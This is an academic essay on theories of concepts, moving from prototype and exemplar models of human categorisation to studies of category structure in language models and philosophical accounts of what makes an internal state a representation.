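Smith and Minda's students saw each word forty times and were told after each answer whether it was right. For more than 200 trials, they put the exceptions in the wrong group about as consistently as they put ordinary words in the right one, although by then they had been corrected about sixteen times on each exception. Then they gradually learned the exceptions too. Smith and Minda's prototype model added up the matching letters, which gives an exception a one-in-six probability of being put in the right group. Both models also allowed for some guessing.

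The researchers fitted both models to each student separately, with the attention weights free to vary, and measured error as the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual answers. Over the first 168 trials the prototype model did better, with an average error of 0.47 against 0.56 for the exemplar model. Over the last 168 the exemplar model did better, with 0.30 against 0.65. The small early difference can still be a sign of prototype use, because in an earlier run of the experiment Smith and Minda found about the same gap between the models for real students as for simulated learners who used only prototypes.

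They explain the shift by the amount of practice each kind of learning gets. Learners practise the general pattern on every trial, but a particular word on only one trial in fourteen. Small categories should therefore favour exemplars, and they did. When the groups contained only four words each, with little family resemblance, the exemplar model led throughout. Drawings of bugs gave the same results as nonsense words. The prototype model's early lead was less dependable, since it did not appear in one of the two experiments with large categories that had no exceptions.

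Nosofsky and Johansen defend a purely exemplar-based account, on which people's attention and sensitivity change as they learn. The table shows how this could work: lowering *s* from 0.6 to 0.2 turns a wrong answer on the exception into a right one. This corresponds to raising *c* from about 3.1 to 9.7, close to Smith and Minda's own estimate of 9.3 for students at the end of the first experiment. The early stage is harder to explain, because students then did very badly on exceptions and very well on typical words. Some exemplar theorists account for this by raising both sums to a power, *γ*, before dividing. With *γ* = 3 and *s* = 0.6, the exemplar model gives 0.98 for the typical word and 0.22 for the exception, much like a prototype model. Smith and Minda object that such a model is "a prototype in exemplar clothing". Whoever is right, storing prototypes and storing exemplars can produce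 almost the same behaviour, which is a reason to look for both inside trained networks, where researchers can inspect what the system has stored.

People may also use both prototypes and exemplars. MacLellan and colleagues simulated the experiment with a program that sorts items into a tree. Each point on the tree stores the probabilities of the feature values among the items below it, so the tips of the branches act as exemplars and the points higher up act as prototypes. The program first misclassified the exceptions and later got them right, as the students did. This depended on a setting that controls how much evidence the program needs before it departs from uniform probabilities, and at low values the program got the exceptions right from the start. The simulation shows that one statistical learner can go through both stages, but it is weak evidence that people's minds work the same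 way.

Results from artificial categories may not hold for natural ones. Bennett and Gobet (2025), in *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts*, report that exemplar models have generally had the advantage on artificial categories with complicated boundaries. That advantage disappeared in a study of more than 500,000 human judgements about natural images.

### What becomes of the contrast with correlations

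All these theories are statistical. If any of them correctly describes human concepts, "statistical" can't be the opposite of "conceptual". The interpolation argument has the same problem, because the exemplar model is an exact theory of interpolation. It classifies a new item by blending the labels of stored items in proportion to their similarity to it. If people recognize cows this way, the fact that a network does too is not evidence that it lacks the concept of a cow.

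A sceptic can still object that responding by degrees of similarity takes little sophistication. In a 1956 experiment, pigeons that had learned to peck at a green light pecked less and less as the colour moved away from green. The exemplar model also covers rote learning. As *s* approaches 0, the model treats each stored item as similar only to itself, and so becomes a lookup table for the items it has seen. Smith and Minda cite an old worry that people do something like this with very small categories, attaching a label to each item with no sense that the items belong together. Psychologists therefore also distinguish grasping a category from memorizing its members, but they treat both as kinds of statistical learning.

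The statistical view of concepts also doesn't determine whether a network is responding to cows or to grass. The equations in prototype and exemplar models work with any feature, so the same formula describes a learner that attends mostly to the ground and one that attends to the animal. To tell them apart, we need to know how much weight the learner gives to grass and whether it can do without grass when the ground is sand.

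The models also don't explain where their features come from. Bennett and Gobet complain that experimenters usually supply them. In one study of how people classify rocks, participants rated the rocks for properties such as shininess and roughness, and the model used these ratings as its input. This explains how people could use shininess to classify rocks, but not how they recognize shininess. A complete statistical theory of concepts would have to start from raw input, as image classifiers do.

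### Objections

Much of the support for this view comes from typicality ratings, which are poor evidence about what a concept is. In 1983 the psychologists Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rate 3 a better example of an odd number than 447. Yet "odd number" has a definition, and 447 satisfies it as fully as 3. People can evidently judge typicality even for a concept that isn't a prototype. The learning experiments avoid this objection because they rely on errors rather than ratings. Smith and Minda's students put the exceptions in the wrong group, while people who understand "odd" may hesitate over 447 but seldom call it even.

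One response is to divide a concept into a prototype, used for quick sorting, and a core, used for considered judgement. For odd numbers the core is the definition, but cows have no agreed definition to serve as the core, so the problems of the classical theory return.

Prototypes also combine badly. A typical pet is perhaps a dog and a typical fish perhaps a trout, but a typical pet fish is brightly coloured, and neither prototype supplies the colour. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that if concepts were prototypes, one could not explain how people understand a combination from its parts. An exemplar theorist can reply that people remember seeing goldfish, and that these memories supply the colour. That seems right about pet fish, but it doesn't explain how people understand "chairs that someone bought on a Wednesday", since such chairs have no typical appearance and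 few people remember any. People could instead combine the cores of concepts, with prototypes adding detail where experience provides it, but then the statistical part of a concept would not be what makes the thought possible. How freely concepts have to recombine is itself disputed.

A further objection is that people know why things have the features they do. If a surgeon alters a dog to look like a raccoon, most people, including children, will say that it is still a dog. According to the theory theory, this is because concepts are like the terms of a scientific theory, and even a child's rough theory of biology makes what is inside an animal more important than its appearance. *Similarity-Based Categorization and Fuzziness of Natural Categories* provides some support, reporting that a thing's appearance tended to affect people's judgments of how typical it was, while its underlying nature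 tended to affect whether they put it in the category.

A defender of similarity can add internal properties to the list of features and give them large weights. The equations would then classify the altered dog correctly, but the explanation would depend on the weights, which in Smith and Minda's models are just the values that fit the data best. The theory theory also has a problem, because if a concept gets its content from its place in a whole theory, then two people with different beliefs about dogs have different concepts of a dog, and it becomes hard to say what they disagree about. I think the raccoon case limits the statistical view more than it refutes it. Similarity may explain how people sort animals at a glance, while something closer to causal knowledge may explain what they say on reflection.

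Fodor's own theory, conceptual atomism, is the most radical alternative. It holds that the concept of a cow has no internal structure and is about cows because of how it is connected to them, whatever its owner believes about them. The theory is modeled on Saul Kripke's account of names. Suppose most people believe only that Kurt Gödel discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic, but a man called Schmitt really discovered it and Gödel stole the work. When those people say "Gödel", they still mean Gödel, not Schmitt, so the description in their heads does not determine whom they are talking about. Likewise, someone with a badly wrong prototype of a cow could still be thinking about cows, and making mistakes about them.

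Atomism offers an account of reference, which similarity theories mostly lack, but it does not explain why people are faster to confirm that apples are fruit than that plums are. Laurence and Margolis therefore combine the two, proposing that a concept is an unstructured representation linked to a prototype, a theory and other bodies of information. On their view, reference depends on the representation's connection to the world, while people use the prototype to categorize things quickly. If they are right, a cow prototype in a network is something that usually accompanies a concept, and a researcher who found one would still have to show that it was connected to cows in the right way.

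The philosopher Edouard Machery argues that prototypes, exemplars and theories have too little in common to form a single natural kind, because they store different information and work in different ways. He concludes that psychologists should stop using the word "concept" and discuss each separately. Critics reply that sciences use many categories whose members share a function rather than a mechanism, and that Machery's standard would rule out plenty of them. Even if Machery is wrong about the word, it is useful to look for each separately when examining a network. A network might have a good prototype of a cow but no stored examples of particular cows and no theory of what makes something a cow, and a single verdict on whether it "has the concept" would hide these differences.

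## Prototypes and exemplars inside trained models

Researchers looking for human-like categories inside networks have mostly checked whether things that people put in the same category have similar activation vectors. It is harder to tell whether the network stores summaries of categories (prototypes) or individual cases (exemplars), because either can produce these similarities.

### Similarity and categories

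Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, compared LLaMA3-70B, a Meta model from 2024, with people. They gave the model descriptions of everyday objects, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had it supply the word, in this case "moon". Each prompt began with one or more demonstrations, which were other descriptions followed by an arrow and the right word. The model named 79.5% of the objects correctly with one demonstration and 89.5% with 24. Further demonstrations barely helped.

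The researchers also tested whether the model was just looking descriptions up in the prompt. They paired the description they were about to ask about with a wrong label, such as a random string of letters, and included the pair as a demonstration. When this was the only demonstration, the model copied the wrong label. As they added correct demonstrations for other objects, it increasingly gave the right word, so its answer did not depend only on the closest match in the prompt. When they shuffled the words of each description, the model still named 77.5% of the objects, so it could do much of the task from the vocabulary alone.

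Xu and colleagues then took the activation vector at the arrow, just before the model names the object. They ranked pairs of objects by how similar their vectors were, and compared the rankings from different prompts using an alignment score, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Alignment with the ranking from 120 demonstrations rose from 0.80 with one demonstration to 0.97 with 24. The model therefore arranged the objects in nearly the same way whichever demonstrations it saw, as long as there were enough.

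This arrangement resembles people's. On a standard set of 999 word pairs, the vectors' similarities correlated at 0.78 with human ratings, compared with 0.46 for older word vectors, which are the same in every context. In another test, the model's vectors predicted 52% of the choices people made when picking the odd one out from pictures of three objects. Guessing would get 33%, and the most any prediction could get is about 68%, because people disagree with each other. The predictions failed most often when people had chosen by colour or texture, which may be hard to learn from text. The vectors also predicted some of the activity in the visual cortex of three people as they looked at pictures of the objects.

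The researchers tested two methods of sorting 962 objects into 23 categories, including animals and food. The first averaged the vectors of each category's members into a prototype, leaving out the object being classified, and chose the category with the nearest prototype. It was right for 90.9% of the objects, or 92.4% with an older set of category labels. The second compared the object with every other object, using a version of the exemplar formula, and was right for 87.5%, or 88.6% with the older labels.

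The prototype method's small lead is not evidence that the model stores prototypes, because the researchers computed the averages themselves and the model may contain nothing that corresponds to them. They also left out objects that belonged to more than one category. Unusual members like these are the most likely to distinguish the prototype theory from the exemplar theory, as the exceptions among Smith and Minda's nonsense words did.

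### Agreement on categories but not on typicality

Models match people's categories much better than they match people's judgements of how typical an item is of its category. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 models with three sets of human judgements from the 1970s, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. An algorithm sorted each model's vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories, without being told which items belonged together. The researchers then scored the clusters' agreement with the human categories, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. The exact level of agreement is uncertain because the paper gives an average of about 0.45 for the models' input layers, but its detailed results for individual language models include no value above 0.29 there.

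Shani and colleagues measured how similar the vector for an item such as "robin" was to the vector for "bird", and correlated this similarity with people's typicality ratings. The table shows some of the results. Word2vec is a method from 2013 that gives each word one fixed vector, and BERT-large is a small language model from 2018.

| Correlation with human typicality ratings | 48 items (1973) | 552 items (1975) | 449 items (1978) |
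|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large, input layer | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| BERT-large, best layer for categories | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3 70B, input layer | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3 70B, best layer for categories | −0.11 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The last two rows concern the model that did so well on categories in Xu and colleagues' tests. Xu and colleagues obtained their vectors from descriptions, while Shani and colleagues used short sentences such as "This is a robin". The typicality measure also has a problem. According to the captions of the detailed results, Shani and colleagues compared each item with the average vector of its cluster, not with the category's name. Only the average is a prototype, so it is unclear whether the low correlations concern prototypes or the association between two words.

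Still, a model can sort things into the right categories without matching people's judgments of typicality. Suppose that people rank four birds from most to least typical as robin, sparrow, owl and penguin. In a model, their distances from the bird prototype are 2, 4, 1 and 3, and all four are at least 10 away from the fish prototype. The nearest prototype then gives the right category for every bird, yet the rank correlation between the distances and people's ranking is zero. Correct sorting requires only that the categories be far enough apart, so it doesn't show that the model orders the members of each category by typicality as people do.

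An overall similarity score also combines everything a vector encodes. The vector for "robin" may reflect that Robin is a person's name, which has nothing to do with how typical robins are of birds. Xu and colleagues partly avoided this problem by measuring along a chosen direction. To rate animals by size, for example, one can subtract the vector for an ant from the vector for a whale and find how far each animal lies along the resulting direction. Across 52 such scales, the median correlation with people's ratings was 0.82. The vectors therefore contained a good deal of graded information, so a low correlation between overall similarity and typicality does not show that a model lacks the information to judge typicality.

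Shani and colleagues suggest a deeper explanation, which is that models compress their categories efficiently while people keep more detail. They score a way of grouping *N* items by

$$\mathcal{L} = \log_2 N - \frac{1}{N}\sum_c n_c \log_2 n_c + \beta D$$

where *n*<sub>c</sub> is the number of items in group *c*, *D* is the average squared distance between an item's vector and its group's average, and *β* sets how much *D* matters. Lower scores are better. The terms before *βD* measure how much information an item's group gives about which item it is. Eight items in two groups of four score 3 − 2 = 1 bit. In four groups of two they score 3 − 1 = 2 bits, but the smaller groups will usually be tighter, which lowers *D*.

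The models' clusters scored better than people's categories, whatever the number of clusters. This is weak evidence about how people think, because the clustering algorithm groups items to make *D* small, while people did not form their categories to suit a model's vectors. Across 13 models, the correlation between this score and the score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning was −0.20, which is not statistically significant.

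Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, studied narrower categories. They asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs, and gave eight models the same task. On average, at most 24% of the five kinds people named most readily were also in a model's top five. The models were much better at going from examples to categories. Given up to ten of people's examples, they picked the right one of the 187 things 84% to 98% of the time. They picked the right one of 12 broader categories, such as plants or vehicles, only 38% to 64% of the time. Wording explains part of this difference. For example, *abete di Natale* ("Christmas tree") contains the Italian word for "fir" but not the word for "plant".

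The researchers also gave models pairs of sentences that differed only in the example they named as a kind of the thing. They tested whether a model gave a higher probability to the sentence with the example that came to people most readily than to the one with the example that came least readily. Guessing would get 50%, and the models scored between 42% and 73%, depending on the model and on how many examples people had produced. They tended to do better when one example came to people much more readily than the other. How readily an example comes to mind is an imperfect measure of typicality, since it also depends on how common the word is. Asking models directly about typicality may give a better picture. Pedrotti and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which ChatGPT's typicality ratings correlated with people's at 0.60 to 0.64.

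### Rules and stored cases

Similarity scores describe how a model's vectors are arranged, but not how the model handles something new. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, tested how transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, handle new cases. Suppose that a red square and a red circle are both called "dax", a blue circle is called "wug", and a learner has to name a blue square. The simplest rule that fits the cases depends only on colour, so a learner that follows it answers "wug". A learner that compares the blue square with stored cases has no strong preference, because the square has the shape of one "dax" and the colour of the "wug". The exemplar formula gives "wug" a probability of 1/(2 + *s*), where *s* is the factor by which similarity is multiplied for each mismatch. When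 *s* is small, this is just under a half.

Small transformers followed the rule completely when they had learned the labels during training and so stored them in their weights. When the labelled cases appeared only in the prompt, they split their answers evenly, like an exemplar model. A language model with 70 billion parameters partly followed the rule even when the cases were in the prompt, while one with a billion parameters behaved like an exemplar model. Small transformers also learned to follow rules from the prompt if their training required it. The architecture therefore doesn't determine which way a model generalizes.

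In this experiment, following a "rule" means relying on as few features as possible. A network can do that without having the right concept, for example by labeling anything on grass a cow.

The Italian lists offer some informal evidence that language models go beyond stored cases. About 18% of the kinds that Llama 3.1 70B listed never occurred in a large collection of Italian web text. Some extended a pattern, for instance from a five-armed candelabrum to a thirteen-armed one. A model that only retrieved members it had read about would be unlikely to do this. This generalization is poor, though, since many of these kinds do not exist.

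The way a network generalizes can also change during training. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones, then much later abruptly starts to get new ones right. By various measures, the network's internal complexity usually falls at the same time, which suggests that it has replaced a list of answers with something more compact. For addition on a clock with 100 hours, for example, a list would need 10,000 entries, one for each possible sum, while a procedure based on rotations covers them all.

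Smith and Minda's students learned in the opposite order, picking up the general pattern first and the exceptions later. Clock addition has a rule with no exceptions, while nobody has found such a rule for identifying cows, so grokking does not show that networks move beyond stored cases for ordinary categories. Category structure in language models also does not always appear late and suddenly. Shani and colleagues followed OLMo-7B through 557,000 training steps. The agreement between its clusters and people's categories rose to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 steps and improved slowly after that.

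### Memorization that looks like abstraction

If a model's final behaviour is ambiguous, the order in which it learns might be more informative. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) examined 450 versions of GPT-2 small saved at successive points in training. They compared verbs such as "give" and "sell", which take a recipient after "to", with verbs of motion such as "go" and "walk", which take a destination. A learner that starts from stored cases should pick up the quirks of individual verbs first, while one that starts from abstractions should first separate the two classes.

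Jian and Manning measured how much GPT-2's next-word predictions differed from verb to verb. Differences between two classes of verbs appeared 50 training steps before differences within them. For another pair of classes, both appeared at the same time. In a program that only counted which words occurred with each verb, differences within classes appeared first. Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2 is biased towards abstraction.

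Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, show that pure memorization can produce the same order. They simulated learners that keep a separate record for each verb and have no representation of classes. One of these learners estimates the probability that word *t* follows a verb as

$$\hat{P}(t) = \frac{\text{count}(t) + k}{n + kV}$$

Here *n* is the number of words it has seen after that verb, *V* is the size of the vocabulary (1,000 in the simulations), and *k* controls how cautious its estimates are. If it has seen one word after "give", then with *k* = 0.001 it assigns that word a probability of 1.001/2, or about 0.5. With *k* = 1, the probability is 2/1,001, or about 0.002.

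An incautious learner therefore reacts strongly to whichever words happen to come first, and these differ from verb to verb. When *k* was 0.1 or less, differences within classes appeared first in at least 98% of runs. The first words have little effect on a cautious learner, and the words that "give" shares with "sell" gradually make their records more alike than those of "give" and "go". When *k* was 1, differences between classes appeared first in 70% of runs and differences within classes in 17%. For a learner with no random variation, differences between classes appeared first in 85% of runs.

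This is partly due to how the differences are detected. Two classes count as separate if they differ more from each other than their members differ among themselves, however small the differences are, but individual verbs count as different only if their average difference passes a fixed threshold.

Houghton and Kapatsinski used artificial data, and they don't claim that GPT-2 memorizes. Their result means that researchers can't use the order of learning to determine whether a model relies on stored cases or abstractions. They also doubt that this distinction makes sense for networks, because much of what a model learns about "give" also applies to "sell". This seems right for a network that stores every verb in the same weights. But the two theories still imply different outcomes when a single case is missing, and researchers can test that.

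For example, the exemplar model with *s* = 0.2 puts Smith and Minda's exception "wysezo" (111101) in the right group with probability 0.71. If the learner loses its stored copy of that word, this probability falls to about 0.02, while the probability for the typical word "gafuzi" (000000) stays at 0.91. A learner that uses only prototypes doesn't store copies of individual words.

Researchers could train a small network with and without a particular case, or find activity specific to that case and suppress it. If the network fails on that case and its close neighbours but does well on the rest of the category, it was relying on a stored case. If suppressing some other state worsens performance across the whole category, including on members the network never saw in training, it was relying on something the members share. Retraining a large language model for each case would be far too expensive.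 Cases in a prompt are easier to study, because each has its own place in the text and researchers can block the model from drawing on it.

### Structure and use

*Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) found signs of categories inside models as they listed items, which tend to come in clusters such as sea animals. While a model listed members of a category, words for that category were more active inside it than while it listed unrelated things, most strongly in the middle layers. Psychologists think people retrieve "shark" and "jellyfish" by first activating a category such as sea animals, and the models may do something similar. But the names already on the list might also activate the category without the category helping to produce the next name.

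*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports a clearer case of structure that models do not evidently use. In all six models it examined, the vectors for numbers were further apart where the number of digits changes, as between 99 and 100, than a smooth scale would predict. Only two of the models could identify this distinction when prompted, so the other four had a category boundary in their activations that they could not apply in the test.

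The evidence from Xu and colleagues has a similar gap. The model does use the vector at the arrow to compute an object's name, but the experiments do not show that it uses the similarities between vectors to sort objects or reason about them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that models "do not necessarily draw on these representations" when they generate ordinary text. Across dozens of models, those whose similarities were closer to LLaMA3-70B's did better on tests of language and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.83. However, larger models with more training data also tended to be closer to LLaMA3-70B, so scale could explain both the closeness and the better results.

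A match between a model's similarities and people's is only a correlation. To show that the model uses its similarities, researchers would have to change the vectors and check that its treatment of the objects changes as predicted.

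## The view that a concept is an internal state with a job

A state may match one of people's categories without the network using it, so some philosophers look instead at the state's role in the system. On their view, a cow feature is a concept of a cow, or something close to one, if the network uses it to deal with cows. This holds even if the feature arose from correlations in the training data, as long as it has a job in the trained network.

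Behaviour alone does not reveal such a state. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, imagines a driver, Maha, who knows one route home by heart and is asked on the way to collect her children from school. If she arrives home with the children, she may have used a map, on her phone or in her head, but she may also have tried every road, or kept turning right out of habit until she reached the school. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, would ground interpretability in behaviour, because they think methods for matching internal states to beliefs or desires are too fragile. The two positions are closer than they sound, since Yetman also requires an internal state to make a difference to behaviour.

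Machine-learning researchers often use "representation" for any numbers a network computes between input and output. Every network has representations in that sense, so the philosophers need stricter conditions.

### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the network uses that information in its task, and if the pattern could misrepresent the property. Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory, not a complete definition, and explains how to measure each one.

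To measure information, researchers train a probe. Let *Z* be the property, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and let *h* be the activations. The mutual information between them is the amount by which knowing *h* reduces uncertainty about *Z*:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

*H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about *Z* before seeing the activations, and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing them. If half the sentences have singular subjects, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. A probe's expected loss on new sentences cannot be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so a loss of 0.3 bits would show that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about number. A probe's failure is much weaker evidence that the information is absent, because a different probe might succeed.

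The information may also be in a form that the rest of the system can't use. The signals leaving the retina contain information about which objects are in view, as *Use and usability* (2026) points out, but the brain has to process them further before it can act on that information.

To test whether a model uses information about grammatical number, researchers remove some of that information from the activations and check whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If the intervention changes this to 50% each, the model was probably using the information. If the model instead switches to "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, the intervention has changed the tense but not the number.

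The intervention must also leave other information intact. If it scrambled the information about which noun is the subject, the model might again waver between "is" and "are", and researchers would wrongly conclude that it had been using number. Harding suggests training probes for other properties and confirming that their predictions barely change. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read number from the activations, so Harding requires the intervention to reduce the certainty of every probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers. Researchers can't test every such probe or control for every other property, so evidence that the model uses number comes in degrees.

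A model misrepresents a property, rather than failing to represent it, when its activations carry information about the property in general but indicate the wrong value for a particular input. The test is to correct the activations for that input and see whether the output improves. In Harding's example, a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. If this is because an internal state marks "waltzes" as a verb, shifting that state towards "noun" should make the model more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

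### Grammatical number

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) had already carried out much of this programme for grammatical number. They studied an LSTM, an older kind of language model that reads a sentence word by word and keeps a memory of what it has read. The hard cases are sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are", in which a noun of the opposite number comes between the subject and the verb.

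When the network ranked the right verb form above the wrong one, probes on its upper layer identified the number correctly about 90% of the time, averaged over the words of the sentence. When it ranked the wrong form higher, the probes' accuracy was only 62% to 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. In these sentences the probes already did worse from the subject onwards, even before the distracting noun appeared, and after that noun their accuracy fell below 50%. This suggests that the activations then tended to indicate the wrong number, which is misrepresentation, although Giulianelli and colleagues describe the information as lost.

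The researchers then shifted the activations at the subject slightly, so that the probe's output moved towards the correct grammatical number, and ran the network on the rest of the sentence. Its accuracy on ordinary sentences rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, but there were only 41 of these, so the gain was three sentences. On 369 nonsense sentences, which had the same grammar but randomly chosen words, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 75.6%, a gain of 18 sentences.

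The correction could have helped only if later steps depended on the corrected activations, so it is evidence of use as well as misrepresentation. The 2022 experiment tested use more directly by erasing information about number, which impaired agreement. The LSTM study did less than that experiment to rule out side effects. The correction hardly changed how well the network predicted text in general, but the researchers did not use probes to check whether it altered other grammatical properties. Most of the errors remained, so either the correction was too small or the network had other problems with these sentences.

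### Maps of Toronto

Yetman gives four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, and the system must be able to exploit that information. Exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state must help cause that behaviour. These conditions overlap heavily with Harding's criteria of information and use, but Yetman disagrees with Harding on two points.

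Harding's criteria apply only relative to a task. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but also how she gets between any other two places in the city. An account that ties the map to one journey misses this. Harding made the criteria relative to a task so that researchers could test them without first settling whether models can represent the world at all. That is reasonable for an experiment on verbs, but concepts are supposed to be available for many purposes, so a state that helps only with verb agreement is a poor candidate for a concept of plurality.

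The other disagreement is about misrepresentation. Harding makes it a condition for representation because representations should help to explain a system's failures as well as its successes. Yetman replies that someone who always holds an accurate map the wrong way round will get lost, and that a driver whose map is right about the highways and wrong about everything else will do well if she keeps to the highways. Yetman concludes that misrepresentation need not be a condition.

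These examples show that accuracy and success do not always occur together, which Harding partly concedes. But the highway map does misrepresent the side streets, and Harding's criterion requires only that misrepresentation be possible. Yetman's example is more of a problem for Harding's test, which would miss the error because correcting the side streets would not improve any journey by highway.

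Dropping the criterion also creates a problem. In ordinary photographs, a state that responds to grass carries information about cows, and a network can use it to label cows fairly reliably. Yetman accepts that what counts as robust behaviour depends on the task and the environment, so the grass state might count as representing cows for someone interested only in ordinary photographs. Without an account of error, we can't say that the state misrepresents an empty meadow.

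### What makes a state wrong

Suppose a state in a network is active when a picture contains a cow, and also when it contains a horse at dusk. If the state stands for whatever activates it, then it stands for both, and its response to the horse was not a mistake. Correlation alone can show that the state differs from a perfect cow detector, but not that it is wrong. A thermometer and a rock both get warmer in the sun. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) says it is natural to distinguish them by the thermometer's function of representing temperature. That function provides a standard by which the thermometer's reading can be false.

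People gave the thermometer its function. Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander appeal to a history of selection to explain how a state can have a function that nobody gave it. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) illustrates the idea with frogs, which snap at little black things that fly past. The habit survived because those things were usually flies, which frogs can eat. A frog that catches something inedible has therefore failed, even if such things always make it snap.

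According to Beckmann and Queloz, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that training is also a history of selection. Training adjusts a network's weights to keep what helps it produce good outputs. If a state survived because it helped the network deal with cows, its function is to indicate cows, and its response to the horse is an error. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) also counts training as the kind of selection that these theories require.

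What counts as an error then depends on what the training selected for. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that most people have not yet heard. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong about Poland but correctly predicts what people are likely to write. Next-token prediction selects only for predicting the text. Further training on human ratings can select for truth, because raters mark answers down for being false. But raters can only reward what they believe, so this training may select partly for answers that seem true.

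A model trained only to predict text might still have states whose job is to track the facts. For example, to imitate someone who is bad at geography, it could first work out a country's real capital and then use that to choose a wrong answer. So the purpose of the whole system doesn't determine the purpose of each state inside it.

Functional accounts also differ on the grass problem. Suppose training preserved a grass-triggered state because it helped the network return "cow" when cows were present. One could say that the state's function is to indicate cows, so it misrepresents an empty meadow as containing them. One could also say that the state correctly indicates grass and that later layers produce the wrong output from it. Harding notes that Millikan emphasizes the part of a system that uses a representation, while Neander emphasizes the part that produces it. The first reading suits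 Millikan's emphasis, and the second suits Neander's.

Another objection is that this view seems to give history too much weight. If someone set a network's weights at random and happened to get an exact copy of a trained model, the two would behave identically. Yet on this view the copy's states could never be wrong, because they have no history of selection. A more practical problem arises when a model learns a word from its prompt. A model that has just read that a red square is a "dax" can misapply the word in its next sentence, although training never gave any of its states the function of indicating daxes. Harding considers it unclear whether learning from a prompt counts as the right kind of history.

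A less demanding view, which Beckmann and Queloz attribute to Ulf Hlobil, is that someone's use of a concept can be wrong as long as other people can assess it as correct or incorrect. Language models plausibly meet this condition, since raters assess them in training and users correct them afterwards. The view also accounts easily for "dax". But people can also correct a clock that runs slow, and few would credit the clock with a concept of time. Correcting a model's answer also does not determine which internal state was at fault, or what that state was about. Finally, something must make the critics' assessments right, because otherwise "Warsaw" would remain the correct answer until people heard the news.

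### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz build a theory of understanding on these ideas. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and distinguish three tiers of it:

- **Conceptual understanding:** the model has a feature that connects the many appearances of one thing or property.
- **State-of-the-world understanding:** the model connects features to each other to record facts, for example by linking Michael Jordan to basketball players, and keeps track of changes.
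- **Principled understanding:** the model has a compact procedure that connects many facts, as the network that learned clock addition did.

A model may have all three and still rely on memorized text or crude shortcuts for some answers, so researchers need to investigate each ability separately.

The case for concepts rests on the first tier. A writer can refer to the Golden Gate Bridge by name, as San Francisco's most famous landmark, or in another language. A model will predict the next words better if it treats these as references to the same thing. Beckmann and Queloz argue that a feature that unifies these references does what a concept does, particularly if, like the bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, it also affects what the model writes.

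However, a feature may group things that a person's concept would keep apart. Beckmann and Queloz mention an "eye" feature that responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in the text face ":)", and to computer code that draws eyes. Someone with the concept of an eye knows that the colon only depicts a pair of eyes. Yet responding to the colon is not an error by the standard of the model's training, which rewards predicting text that contains such faces. The feature may therefore stand for something like "eyes are relevant here" rather than for eyes. As Beckmann and Queloz explain, a model learns a distinction only if it helps with prediction, so its features need not draw the same distinctions as people's concepts.

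### The compression objection

Beckmann and Queloz also report an objection that applies to any match between a model's states and the world. A good predictor of text is also a good compressor of it, because the ideal number of bits for recording a token is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that the predictor gave it. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. If the text consists of diaries, an efficient compressor will have some internal variable that goes up and down with the season, because what people write depends partly on the season. Since any efficient compressor would have such a variable, finding it does not show that it is about the season. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) likewise argues that a state can share a lot of information with something in the world without representing it, because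 representation also requires the system's operations to be sensitive to what the state is about.

Beckmann and Queloz reply by appealing to Yetman's and Williams's conditions. Williams requires that a match have effects inside the system and that it help to explain the system's success. If the shades of the neurons in someone's brain happened to mirror something outside, the match would have no effects, because no process in the brain responds to those shades. Other matches don't help to explain the system's success, even though the internal side has effects. For example, the distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to mirror the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain used the distances between its patterns, the asteroids would not explain how the frog catches flies.

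These conditions exclude coincidences, but a compressor's season variable meets them. It has a use, because the compressor predicts words with it, and it can be wrong, because the predictions would get worse if it had its winter value during a diary entry about July. Yetman accepts the implication that a compressor can have representations, and treats compression as a way of forming them rather than an alternative to having them. This is a good reply to anyone who says that a compressor represents nothing. But use and error show only that the variable has a job, not whether it is about the season or just the words people use in each season, since these go together in nearly all diaries.

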